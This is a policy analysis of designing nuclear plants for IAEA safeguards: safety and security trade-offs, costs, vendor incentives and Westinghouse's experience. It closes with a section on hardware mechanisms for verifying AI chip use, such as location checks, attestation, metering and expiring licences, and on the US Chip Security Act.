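| A compact building | Better resistance to earthquakes | A smaller area to guard, but possibly fewer barriers | Enough room for instruments and a view of the fuel |

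**Emergency exits.** A door that opens freely from the inside but has no handle on the outside partly resolves the conflict between safety and security. If it is heavy and has an alarm, it delays intruders. It doesn't stop an employee from setting off a fire alarm and walking out with stolen material, so the exits could lead to an assembly point inside the outer fence, where guards can check people once the danger has passed.

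How much inspectors care about an emergency exit depends on the plant. Nobody could carry a four-metre spent fuel assembly and its shielding through an ordinary one. But at a pyroprocessing plant, one person might be able to carry an ingot of about 20 kg that could contain a significant quantity of plutonium. The IAEA would probably want a radiation detector at every exit there, including the emergency exits.

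Locked doors also delay operators who need to reach a valve during an accident. Passive cooling eases this conflict, because a five-minute delay at a door matters much less if the core can stay cool for many hours without operator action.

Cables for the IAEA's safeguards equipment need openings in the reactor containment, which must stay leak-tight. The early planning that the IAEA recommends in its reactor guide also settles this conflict, because engineers can seal and test these openings along with all the others.

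The equipment at either end of the cable can also cause safety problems. Kovacic and Renda (2025), in *Considering International Safeguards During the Design of Advanced Reactors*, give the example of an IAEA equipment cabinet that collapses in an earthquake and hits a component needed for safety. The designer can anchor the cabinet more strongly or put it somewhere else. The forum also wants safeguards instruments to keep working when the plant is not operating normally. Separate batteries would allow this without taking emergency power from the cooling system.

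**Entry to sensitive rooms.** The forum recommends that a plant's security plan provide for inspectors' access, or for another way to verify what is in a closed room. Temporary closures are the hard case because guards should keep everyone out during a real attack, but the host state controls the guards and could declare a false alert to keep inspectors away. A seal on the door and an IAEA camera facing it would at least show whether anyone had entered during the closure.

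Williams and colleagues found that access control can also help inspectors, because it gives them some assurance that nobody has entered a room improperly. But the entry records belong to the operator, so inspectors need a way to check them. Frequent inspections make theft by an employee harder. But inspectors also learn a lot about the plant's defences, and Williams and colleagues mention that an inspector could become an insider threat.

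A layout that improves both safety and security is sometimes worse for safeguards. Safety engineers separate duplicate sets of equipment so that one fire cannot destroy both, and saboteurs then have to go further to reach the two sets. But the separation also makes the building larger and more complicated, so a state can more easily hide a room from inspectors. It is better to keep the sets apart and have inspectors check the whole building against the drawings during construction, while the rooms are still open.

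**Data leaving the plant.** The forum notes that regulators may require one-way links between different parts of a plant's network. Such links suit safeguards well, because the IAEA needs to receive data but not to send commands to the reactor. But the agency couldn't restart a faulty camera or request missing data over a strictly one-way link, so the equipment would need plenty of local storage and occasional visits from a technician.

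The operator's security staff may also want to check whether the data reveals sensitive details, such as the position of a guard post. They can't do this if the agency encrypts everything. If the agency only signs the data digitally, the staff could read it but couldn't change it without the agency noticing. However, the host state would then also see exactly what the cameras show, including any blind spots.

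A small reactor building is harder for a missile to hit, but one explosion may destroy several safety systems at once. Radiation may also keep inspectors out of crowded areas while the reactor is running. The forum wants designers to provide another means of verification in such places, which probably means permanent instruments and the space to maintain them. The designer has to reserve that space before settling the size of the building.

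### Measures that help more than one field

The containment is the clearest example of a structure that helps all three fields. It holds in radioactivity, resists attack and leaves few ways to remove fuel unnoticed. According to the forum, a reactor vessel that can hold its own melted core also helps safety and safeguards, because it limits the release of radioactivity and inspectors would at least know where the fuel was. Small water-cooled reactors may be able to hold a melted core more easily than large ones because their fuel gives off less heat after shutdown.

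Underground siting protects a reactor against aircraft and leaves fewer routes to watch. Nguyen and colleagues add that it can make communication between attackers harder, but the designer then has to ensure that the guards' radios and the inspectors' data links still work. The forum warns that building underground can create new risks such as flooding, and workers may have further to climb in an emergency. Small reactors with passive cooling should suffer less from a flooded pump room, but their sensors and electrical equipment would still need protection.

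Keeping nuclear material in fewer places gives inspectors fewer stores to check but, as Williams and colleagues point out, makes each store more attractive to thieves. Safety engineers limit how much material can sit together, because too much in the wrong arrangement could start a chain reaction. One guarded building with several separately sealed compartments would satisfy most of these demands.

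The operator's nuclear material accounts serve security as well as safeguards, because they can reveal an employee who steals a little at a time. They sometimes serve safety too, as when they helped reveal a leak at the British Thorp plant.

Sharing instruments is more difficult, because one of the parties sharing them is the one that safeguards are meant to check. The forum says that the IAEA will not use a plant's security cameras for safeguards, so a designer can't save money by installing one set for both. The two systems can still share lighting and suitable mounting positions if neither blocks or interferes with the other.

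Other sensors are easier to share. A plant already measures temperatures, flows and power to run its operations, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest comparing these readings with what the declared operations should produce. This could reveal a fault, an intruder or a diversion, and would need fewer extra instruments. But inspectors would have to know that the readings were genuine, and doubt about this was the weakness of many shared instruments at Rokkasho. Some of the savings from sharing therefore go into tamper-resistant housings, digital signatures and software checks.

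Nguyen and colleagues also discuss *blockchain*, a way of storing records that makes them hard to change later. Two projects to explore its use in IAEA safeguards began in 2017. Blockchain could protect a reading once it is recorded, but if the operator has tampered with the sensor, it will preserve a false reading. A physical seal on the sensor would probably be a better first investment.

### The argument against full integration

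Although many design choices affect safety, security and safeguards alike, the three fields are hard to combine in one analysis with one team and one measure of risk. The biggest obstacle is that safety deals with accidental failures, such as burst pipes, while security and safeguards deal with thieves and governments, who can study the defences and change their plans. Safety engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but predicting an attack would require knowing the attackers' motives and strategy, so security analysts usually assume that an attack will happen.

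This makes safety and security hard to compare, though not always impossible. Suppose a new locked door would cut attackers' chance of success from 21% to 11%, but would also slow down operators, adding one severe accident per million years of operation. If a successful attack and an accident were equally harmful, the door would be worthwhile if the plant could expect more than one attack every 100,000 years. Across the world's 400 or so power reactors, that would be one attack every 250 years. A designer could make a sensible decision by judging whether attacks are likely to be more frequent than that, without knowing the exact rate.

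Diversion of nuclear material is harder to include in a single score because its harm is a possible nuclear weapon, and there is no obvious way to weigh that against radiation doses from an accident. A single score would also let a designer offset weak safeguards with extra safety, which the IAEA could not accept.

Secrecy is a more practical problem. The state keeps its design basis threat confidential, and IAEA inspectors would not want the operator to know the timing of unannounced visits. The forum suggests using a more generic adversary in some joint studies so that people without security clearance can take part. That should be enough for early layout decisions, but someone with clearance would still have to check the design against the actual design basis threat.

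The fields also answer to different authorities. A national regulator can approve a plant's safety and security, but only the IAEA can decide whether its inspectors have enough access. Even a national regulator responsible for all three fields may struggle to integrate them. The Canadian regulator offers companies an early design review with 19 subject areas, one of which combines security, safeguards and the robustness of the plant. The forum reports good cooperation between the regulator's specialists but says that integration needs further work. The British regulator applied a new security approach, meant to fit better with safety, in its assessment of a large reactor design, which ended in 2022. The forum calls this only the beginning of closer integration.

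Safety may also come to dominate security and safeguards. The forum describes a method by DeMuth and Badwan, developed for spent fuel stores, that puts safety at the centre because its requirements are more complex. Designers first combine the operator's material accounting with IAEA safeguards. They then combine safety with security and, separately, with safeguards, before merging the results. If a safety feature interferes with security, they have to change the feature and check again, so safety doesn't automatically take priority. The first step puts the host state's accounts and the inspectors' checks into one design, so the designer has to make sure the inspectors can still work independently.

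The forum concludes that full integration would be "complex and challenging", and that regulators need not change the principles by which they assess each field. It recommends putting security and safeguards staff on the design team and using a structured process to find conflicts. This seems better than full integration, because most of the conflicts above require early discussion of specific features, such as a door or a cable, rather than a common theory of risk.

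The timing of checks for conflicts matters more than the choice of method. DeMuth and Badwan would check between the preliminary and final designs how a change made for safety, security or safeguards affects the other two. By then the project may have committed most of its costs, so a team that waited could find a conflict over the layout and be unable to afford to fix it.

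## Costs, incentives and the reluctance of vendors and operators

The IAEA's main commercial argument for planning safeguards early is that changing a finished layout is expensive. In its 2014 guide for reactor designers, the IAEA estimates that safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a nuclear power plant's capital cost if designers address them early. Most vendors are not eager to do this, despite the low cost.

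### The 0.1% estimate

The 0.1% figure is a best case, not an average. The IAEA gives no calculation for it and doesn't say whether it covers only equipment and cabling or also the time that the operator's staff spend with inspectors. For projects that plan late, the guide says only that the cost can be "significantly more", so a vendor can't work out the saving from planning early.

The estimate probably also assumes a large plant, like the light water reactor that is the guide's main example. If a large reactor cost $10 billion and a microreactor $100 million (both prices are invented), 0.1% would be $10 million for the large reactor and $100,000 for the microreactor. NNSA says that drilling one hole for a camera in a finished wall can cost more than $100,000. Cameras are no cheaper for a small reactor, so the percentage is presumably higher.

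The guide uses a hypothetical project from systems engineering to show why early planning saves money. Conceptual design accounts for 8% of the lifetime cost, the rest of the design 7%, development and testing 35%, and operation and disposal 50%. The cost of correcting a design mistake rises by orders of magnitude as the project proceeds. This is a fair picture of large projects in general, but it contains no data about safeguards.

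### What retrofits have cost

Few figures exist for actual retrofits, and some are small. Canada's new equipment for tracking spent fuel costs a few hundred thousand dollars per CANDU reactor, far less than 0.1% of the price of a large reactor. The $100 million spent on new glove boxes in Japan was for a plant that handled plutonium powder, where material accounting had failed. The IAEA lists power supplies and data links among the most expensive things to retrofit at a reactor, but gives no figures.

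Mayhew writes that in the 1980s the IAEA began to consider using unattended monitoring systems widely, and decided that it could install them wherever savings from fewer inspections would cover the cost of the equipment within three years. Former IAEA officials later wrote that installation was "costly, time consuming" and "had considerable impact on the operator", and that compromises had made safeguards less effective. The three-year test seems to have counted the savings on inspections but not the disruption to the plant, so a retrofit could pass it and still be a bad deal for the operator.

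Delay could easily cost more than the equipment. If an owner has borrowed $10 billion at 5%, the interest is about $1.4 million a day, so a week's delay costs about as much as the IAEA's whole 0.1%. A retrofit that held up the first fuel loading or reopened a licence would be very expensive. But public examples of reactors that opened late because of safeguards are hard to find, which makes the risk difficult for a vendor to price.

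### Who pays and who saves

The designer spends engineers' time and floor space on early planning, but the operator and the IAEA get most of the savings. The operator avoids retrofits and spends fewer days escorting inspectors, and the IAEA needs fewer inspector-days. The designer benefits only if buyers care enough about those savings to choose its reactor or pay more for it.

*Security by Design Business Case Development* (Nelson, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the same problem in physical protection. It starts from the hypothesis that designers have no reason to invest in security, because once the plant is built they don't pay the security costs or earn anything from security. Research money is also limited, so designers spend it on the reactor concept, safety and licensing, which help them raise more. The incentive is probably even weaker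 for safeguards, because the IAEA pays its own inspectors, whereas guards are a large yearly expense that a buyer is likely to ask about.

The long wait for any savings makes this worse. If a start-up's investors want a return of 15% a year, a dollar saved in 15 years is worth about 12 cents today. A safeguards feature would have to save more than $8 later for every dollar spent now. If only one in ten such designs is built, the figure rises to about $80. A company that sells many identical reactors can spread the cost over all of them, but it can't count on those sales while it is designing the first one.

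### The eVinci microreactor

Westinghouse, the American reactor company, has examined these questions for its eVinci microreactor. The whole plant would fit in four shipping containers, take less than 30 days to install, and run for at least eight years on one load of fuel. According to Mayhew, Westinghouse identified four possible effects of safeguards on the business case for an advanced reactor:

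- higher capital and operating costs;
- extra design work and delays;
- more uncertainty about the final cost and the launch date;
- access to markets in countries that require international safeguards.

In 2023 the company concluded that safeguards by design had a net positive effect on eVinci, where it had considered safeguards from the beginning.

Since the first three effects are all drawbacks, this conclusion depends on the fourth. But a reactor in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement will come under safeguards whether or not its designer planned for them. Early planning can make such a sale quicker or cheaper, but it doesn't create the market. A better test would compare the cost of planning early with the cost of planning late, but Westinghouse seems to have had trouble estimating the cost of planning early. In *Implementing Safeguards by Design for an Advanced Reactor*,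 Wood, Bredenkamp and Grice say that how to estimate the extra cost of safeguards built into the design is still unresolved. For example, if a cable duct serves both the operator and the IAEA, it is unclear how much of its price should count as a safeguards cost. They recommend resolving the economic uncertainty as early as possible and setting a definite period in the schedule for introducing safeguards into each major subsystem.

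Westinghouse also limits how far safeguards may affect the project. *Westinghouse Electric Company*, by Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice, sets out three guiding principles: safeguards by design should not interfere substantially with the schedule or with safety-critical systems, should leave room for unconventional safeguards, and should resolve uncertainties early. The first principle is reasonable for a company with competitors, but it suggests that the schedule would usually take priority in a serious conflict. The four containers also leave little room for IAEA sensors. Westinghouse can't know all the requirements until it knows which country the reactor is going to, and adapting a factory-built product for each customer would lose some of the savings from building identical units.

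### The deadlock

Mayhew calls the wider problem a catch-22. The IAEA can't endorse designs or single out companies, and it lacks the staff and money to approach them all. Governments look to industry to act, and the officials who run their support programmes are sometimes also reluctant to favour one company. Industry, when it considers safeguards at all, looks to the IAEA.

The IAEA's task on small modular reactors lets companies work with the agency if their governments take part. Without such an arrangement, even a willing vendor can be unable to proceed. *Reactor Designer Lessons learned on the Approach to Safeguards by Design*, by Bredenkamp, Caretti and colleagues, describes Westinghouse's difficulties with the AP300, a smaller version of its AP1000 reactor. Design information normally goes from the plant's owner to the national authority and then to the IAEA, but the AP300 had no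 buyers yet, so it had no owner to start the process.

Westinghouse's engineers also find the IAEA's guidance too general to design from. They want to know how bright the lighting must be, how long the backup power must last, how large the equipment cabinets are and where everything goes. Without these details, they say, designers use industrial safety codes for lighting and passage widths, which probably won't meet inspectors' needs. Whitlock and colleagues confirm that safeguards have no engineering standard, only best practices.

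The complaint is only partly fair. The IAEA's reactor guide refers designers to another publication for the size and infrastructure needs of the agency's equipment, and the equipment's exact position cannot be decided until the plant's layout is known. But the agency could publish allowances for space, power and lighting generous enough for almost any country. Westinghouse already favours a conservative standard system for all its customers. Some of the capacity would go unused, but a spare cable duct costs little to include at the design stage.

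Confidentiality is another obstacle, and Bredenkamp and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements to protect vendors' secrets. They would also like to exchange rough drafts with the agency instead of complete formal submissions, which they think could cut the wait for an answer from months or years to weeks. This would also mean showing the agency unfinished ideas, so the two proposals probably have to be adopted together.

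Many engineers also know little about safeguards. Whitlock and colleagues say that the subject is not widely taught in nuclear engineering courses, and that engineers in nuclear-weapon states rarely see IAEA safeguards in operating plants. This affects large companies as well as start-ups. Westinghouse's *Bridging the Gap* (2025) notes that all the company's recent AP1000s are in nuclear-weapon states, where it did not have to install safeguards systems. Westinghouse therefore has no fully safeguarded AP1000 to copy for its planned reactors in Poland and Bulgaria.

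Westinghouse's experience with the AP300 suggests that awareness isn't enough to overcome these difficulties, although Whitlock and colleagues argue that it can largely do so. The company has trained its staff and considered changes to the layout, but its engineers say they can do very little more until the IAEA tells them what equipment to expect and where.

### Why safety by design took hold

The US Energy Department had more success with safety. Hockert and Burbank (2010), in *Safeguard By Design Lessons Learned from DOE Experience Integrating Safety into Design*, studied how the department introduced a standard for considering safety early in the design of its own nuclear facilities. The department acted because large projects had run late and over budget, and because the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, was holding public hearings on safety in design.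 In December 2005 the deputy secretary ordered new rules. The department had planned to issue the standard in 2006 but did not finish it until March 2008. Vance and Hockert (2009), in *Review and Analysis of Development of "Safety by Design" Requirements*, thought the standard might have failed if senior managers had been less committed.

The standard requires each project to form a team of designers and safety experts and to write a safety strategy early in conceptual design, which the department must approve. Hockert and Burbank recommended something similar for safeguards, with the basic approach agreed before preliminary design begins. But they found much weaker pressure to adopt it. The IAEA could inspect only a few of the department's facilities and chose even fewer, so contractors had very little interest in a process for international safeguards alone, and much more in one that also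 covered physical protection and the department's own material accounting. Hockert and Burbank therefore suggested adding international safeguards to that broader process, at little extra cost. This is probably the easiest way to get safeguards into an American project, although it could improve only physical protection.

The department also mistakenly treated the standard as a matter for designers and safety analysts, although project managers decide the order of the work and who joins the team. The managers took little interest until the formal review, which lasted nearly a year and led to substantial changes. The IAEA could learn from this, because it likewise wrote its reactor guide mainly for designers and operators, though it includes some advice for project managers.

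Even with the right audience, the IAEA can only try to persuade a private vendor, whereas the department owned the facilities and could give its contractors orders. Hockert and Burbank warned that conditions specific to the department might have distorted their conclusions.

### Licensing, buyers, exports and money

Licensing rules could give vendors and operators some of the incentive they lack. Mayhew quotes IAEA guidance that the "most effective option" would be to make international safeguards a standard part of design and licensing, but in 2024 found no state that required this. The European Union has since required it through the Euratom regulation under which Newcleo submitted its reactor design. World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review* (2025) calls safeguards by design "a mandatory requirement" of the regulation. The European Commission (2025)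 says the provisions apply to certain complex installations, including new plants, major modifications and decommissioning. The regulation binds all 27 member states, including France, which has nuclear weapons. No country outside the EU appears to have adopted a similar rule.

The EU's rule relies on new formats and time limits for declaring a plant's basic technical characteristics, according to the explanatory text on EU Monitor. Officials can easily tell whether a company has met a deadline, but without an engineering standard it is harder to tell whether the company has designed the plant well for inspectors. A regulator could check the process instead, by asking for an early safeguards strategy and a drawing of the space set aside for equipment. The duty to declare also falls on operators, so a vendor with no customer yet may be able to wait.

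Buyers could demand safeguards by design in their specifications, since they will have to live with the inspections. Third Way's *Preparing Advanced Nuclear for Global Deployment* argues that reactors designed to be easy to safeguard have a competitive advantage abroad. The evidence from large reactors is not encouraging, since Poland and Bulgaria are going ahead with AP1000s although none has operated under full IAEA safeguards. Their risk is small, because the IAEA has long experience with pressurised water reactors like the AP1000. The buyer of a molten salt reactor would have more reason to ask about safeguards, but a country new to nuclear power may lack the specialists to do so.

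Export conditions would reach designers in nuclear-weapon states more directly. A government could refuse an export licence until the vendor had consulted the IAEA. But a country that did this alone would burden its own companies and help their foreign rivals. Reactor exporters already have a voluntary code, the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct, which the IAEA's guide cites for its provisions on safeguards. Supplier governments could agree to make early consultation a condition of every export licence, but that would require the United States, Russia and China to cooperate.

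Any of these rules would send more designers to the IAEA, which would need staff to answer them. The agency's regular budget has long been almost flat in real terms, and Mayhew wants governments to contribute more, especially those that hope to deploy small reactors. More money wouldn't persuade an uninterested vendor to consult the IAEA, but compulsory consultation without more staff could cause the delays that vendors already fear. It would make sense to fund the reviewers first and reserve detailed reviews for novel designs.

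The IAEA made safeguards by design a central theme of its safeguards symposium in Vienna in November 2026. The plans for the symposium included an evening for industry and a training day for engineers, designers and project managers. Madden quotes Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, describing the agency's circumstances before the event as more "financially strained than ever before". Xinhua reported that, at the opening, Aparo listed closer work with industry and regulators on reactor design among the achievements since the previous symposium in 2022, but its article does not give the number of designs that had changed.

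## AI chips designed for verification

AI chips are the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. They share some of the properties that make fuel assemblies easy to safeguard. Each is a physical object that can be identified individually, and few companies can make one. NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider hardware a more promising place to check what AI developers do than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could cover them without affecting other electronics.

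Computation is harder to verify than nuclear fuel because it leaves little evidence behind. Inspectors who miss a year at a reactor can still measure the plutonium in its fuel. But a chip used for a year to train a model looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather, so the work has to be recorded as it happens.

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function built into a chip or its surroundings that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. O'Gara and colleagues use the term to include network equipment and features that need only new firmware (software stored in the device). Engineers are much closer to verifying where a chip is than what it is computing.

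### Location by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 750 km away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

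A quick reply proves that the chip with that key was in the area at that moment. Network congestion can also delay replies, so a slow one proves little, and an honest owner with a poor connection might need another kind of check. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to tell most countries apart, but not to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

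A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A location check on a chip in Malaysia would give the same result whether or not a Chinese company was renting its computing power.

Location verification is the most mature of the mechanisms that work on the chip itself. Engineers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA could probably add it through a firmware update with little work. However, the result is only as trustworthy as the secret key. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

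### Signed reports of identity and software

*Attestation* is a signed report from a chip about what it is and what firmware it runs. NVIDIA sells chips that can produce these reports and offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that uses them. According to NVIDIA, a program on the customer's server collects measurements from the chip, which signs them using a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. An NVIDIA server then compares the measurements with reference values recorded when the company built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or when the customer requests it.

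A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered the firmware or settings the check covers, but not what the customer computed. NVIDIA does the checking itself, so a foreign government would have to trust an American company, rather as if a reactor's vendor inspected the IAEA's seals. The service monitors three generations of chips but offers attestation only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100, a chip from the older Hopper generation.

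O'Gara and colleagues want chips to report on the work they do, such as how much computation a training run used, what data went into it, or how a model performed in a test, without revealing the model. These reports would be far more useful for an international agreement, but producing them requires more research.

### Counting operations

Some laws already depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. But regulators rely on the developers' own figures (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A meter on the chip could count the operations independently.

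No single chip would come near these thresholds. An H100 that sustained a plausible 400 trillion operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips for that long. A verifier would have to add up thousands of readings and know which chips had worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could help show which ones were connected.

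H100s already have counters for operations and data transfers, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. They might be adequate for a cooperative cloud company under domestic regulation. A stronger proposal, from the researcher James Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. These would take up little space, since each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari rates metering as needing research and development, and cites a finding that there are no functional prototypes.

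Even a perfect meter would count operations without showing their purpose. The count also becomes less informative as algorithms improve, because developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, a problem that has no equivalent for the IAEA's plutonium threshold.

### Licences that expire

A chip could also require a valid licence to work. The owner would load a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computation. The chip would check the signature and deduct each operation from the allowance, and the owner would need a new licence when it ran out. Researchers call this *offline licensing* because the chip does not need a permanent connection.

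A licence limits a chip's use but proves very little about that use, because a chip that keeps running shows only that somebody issued a licence. But licensing, like an intrinsic barrier in a reactor, would still have an effect after a government expelled the inspectors, because the issuer could withhold further licences and the chips would stop once their allowances ran out.

Buyers would dislike it for the same reason. An issuer could cut off a customer over an unrelated dispute, and a stolen signing key could undermine the whole system at once. Ansari lists enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

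### Flexible guarantees

Petrie and others in a group around Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, have proposed a more general device called the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG). A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor every instruction and data transfer in or out. It could count operations across many chips without counting any twice, and block work that broke an agreed rule. It could also confirm compliance without disclosing the model. Because the rules would be software, governments could raise a threshold or add a test later without replacing the hardware.

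FlexHEG could in principle prove more than any of the simpler mechanisms, but so far it exists only as a design. Ansari notes that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The flexibility is also a risk for the owner, who has to trust whoever approves the updates.

The group wants the design to be open source so that rival governments can study it. Those governments would still need to know that the factory had followed the design. Inspectors check a reactor by walking through it with the drawings, which they can't do with a chip of 80 billion transistors. Governments might have to observe production and take randomly chosen chips apart, which the manufacturer would probably resist.

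### When the owner holds the chip

An owner who wants to cheat has years alone with the hardware, much as a host state has control of its nuclear plant. O'Gara and colleagues say the hardware's protection may have to withstand attackers with a government's resources. Ansari replies that verification needs only *tamper-evident* hardware, which shows traces of an attack, as the IAEA's seals do.

This is the right standard, but a seal works because an inspector eventually looks at it. If a chip stops reporting, the owner may have opened it or it may have burnt out. In a data centre with 100,000 chips and an annual failure rate of 1%, a thousand would stop reporting every year without any tampering, and somebody would have to examine them. Chips designed for verification would therefore still need outside checks, including visits.

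NVIDIA's best-known objection is that verification could create backdoors, or hidden ways into a chip. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports mandatory location checks, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and replies that timing a signal gives nobody hidden access. That reply is convincing for location checks, although any new firmware can contain mistakes. It doesn't work for expiring licences, which are meant to let an outsider disable the chip.

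Privacy depends on how much information leaves the data centre. A location accurate to 50 miles adds little to what a regulator already has in the export paperwork. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and what errors they produce. The program that collects this data cannot change the chips' settings, and NVIDIA has published its code, so customers can check what it sends. They might still not want their supplier to see how heavily they use their chips. A mechanism that reported only whether a total had passed a threshold would be less intrusive.

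The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA, has fought mandatory tracking, and industry lobbyists say such rules would constrain American chip companies. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report on six shipment-tracking companies that argue the opposite, but they have a commercial interest in tracking. O'Gara and colleagues argue more convincingly that reliable verification could help sales, because the US government would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers use.

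The fear of losing customers has some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. But NVIDIA has since told investors not to expect any revenue from China, so location checks could hardly reduce its sales there, and buyers elsewhere have few equally good alternatives. Chips that need a licence to run would be harder to sell to foreign governments, because Washington could stop them working by letting the licences expire.

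### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's response

The United States is close to requiring some form of location verification. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, told Reuters before introducing a bill in May 2025 that he wanted to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. The Center for AI Safety says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the law does not *require* them.

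The bill's deadline and accepted methods have changed. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A later amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and called for technology that was already feasible when the law took effect. It accepted signal-delay checks, but also on-site audits and certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. An exporter could therefore comply with that version without changing a chip, which makes it more a rule about tracking inventory than a push for verification by design.

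The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that NVIDIA representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not comment. The demonstrations support Foster's position on location checks.

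On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but the final text was not yet public on 4 December. At a hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China.

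In December 2025, NVIDIA presented its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as optional and said that its chips had no tracking hardware. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single leading developer was using to train its models in 2025. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. No chipmaker appears to have shipped a tamper-resistant meter or an expiring licence for verification.

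The drafts of the act covered exports, so chips that stayed in the United States would not need a location check. As with nuclear safeguards, the country that designs the technology would face fewer checks than its customers. This imbalance may be acceptable for catching smugglers, but another government would be very unlikely to agree to it in a treaty that limits AI development in both countries.

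### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Chips have one large advantage over reactors, which is that the old ones soon become a small share of the total. If sales have always grown by a factor *g* each year, the total ever sold grows by the same factor. After *n* years it is *g*ⁿ times what it was when a requirement began, and the share made under the requirement is:

share = 1 − *g*⁻ⁿ

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. The table uses that growth rate and adds a case in which sales stop growing on the day the requirement begins. It also includes nuclear reactors for comparison, starting with 400 existing reactors and adding ten a year, with no closures.

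| Years after the requirement begins | Computing power, growth of 2.5 | Computing power, sales stop growing | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 2% |
| 2 | 84% | 65% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 79% | 9% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 88% | 17% |

These shares measure computing power. New chips' share of the number of chips would rise more slowly, because each generation is faster. If chips improved 1.4-fold a year, for example, their number would grow about 1.8-fold a year, and 69% of all chips would be new after two years. The calculation also assumes that every new chip complies, including those sold in the United States and those made by other countries' manufacturers. It ignores retirement, which would raise the share of new chips because owners would usually scrap the oldest first.

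A reactor designer who leaves out a cable duct may affect inspections for 60 years, whereas a chip designer can correct a mistake in the next generation of chips. But the mechanisms have to be developed first, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop metering and another 4 years to deploy it widely. At Epoch AI's growth rate, 84% of computing power would be new after two years, so the deployment estimate looks cautious. If development began in January 2027, metering would cover 84% of computing power between mid-2030 and early 2033.

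The percentages also don't show how much unmetered hardware would remain. Total computing power would grow about fourfold if development took 18 months and 39-fold if it took four years, and all of it would lack meters. A cheat needs only enough for one training run, whatever share of the world total that is, and better algorithms would make the old chips more useful for this every year. Starting development two years sooner would therefore do more good than speeding up deployment by two years.

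Location checks could start much earlier, because chips already in use may need only a firmware update. The Foundation for American Innovation expects this to work even for chips already exported. A smuggler would have no reason to install the update, but investigators could ask the original buyers about every chip that failed to respond.

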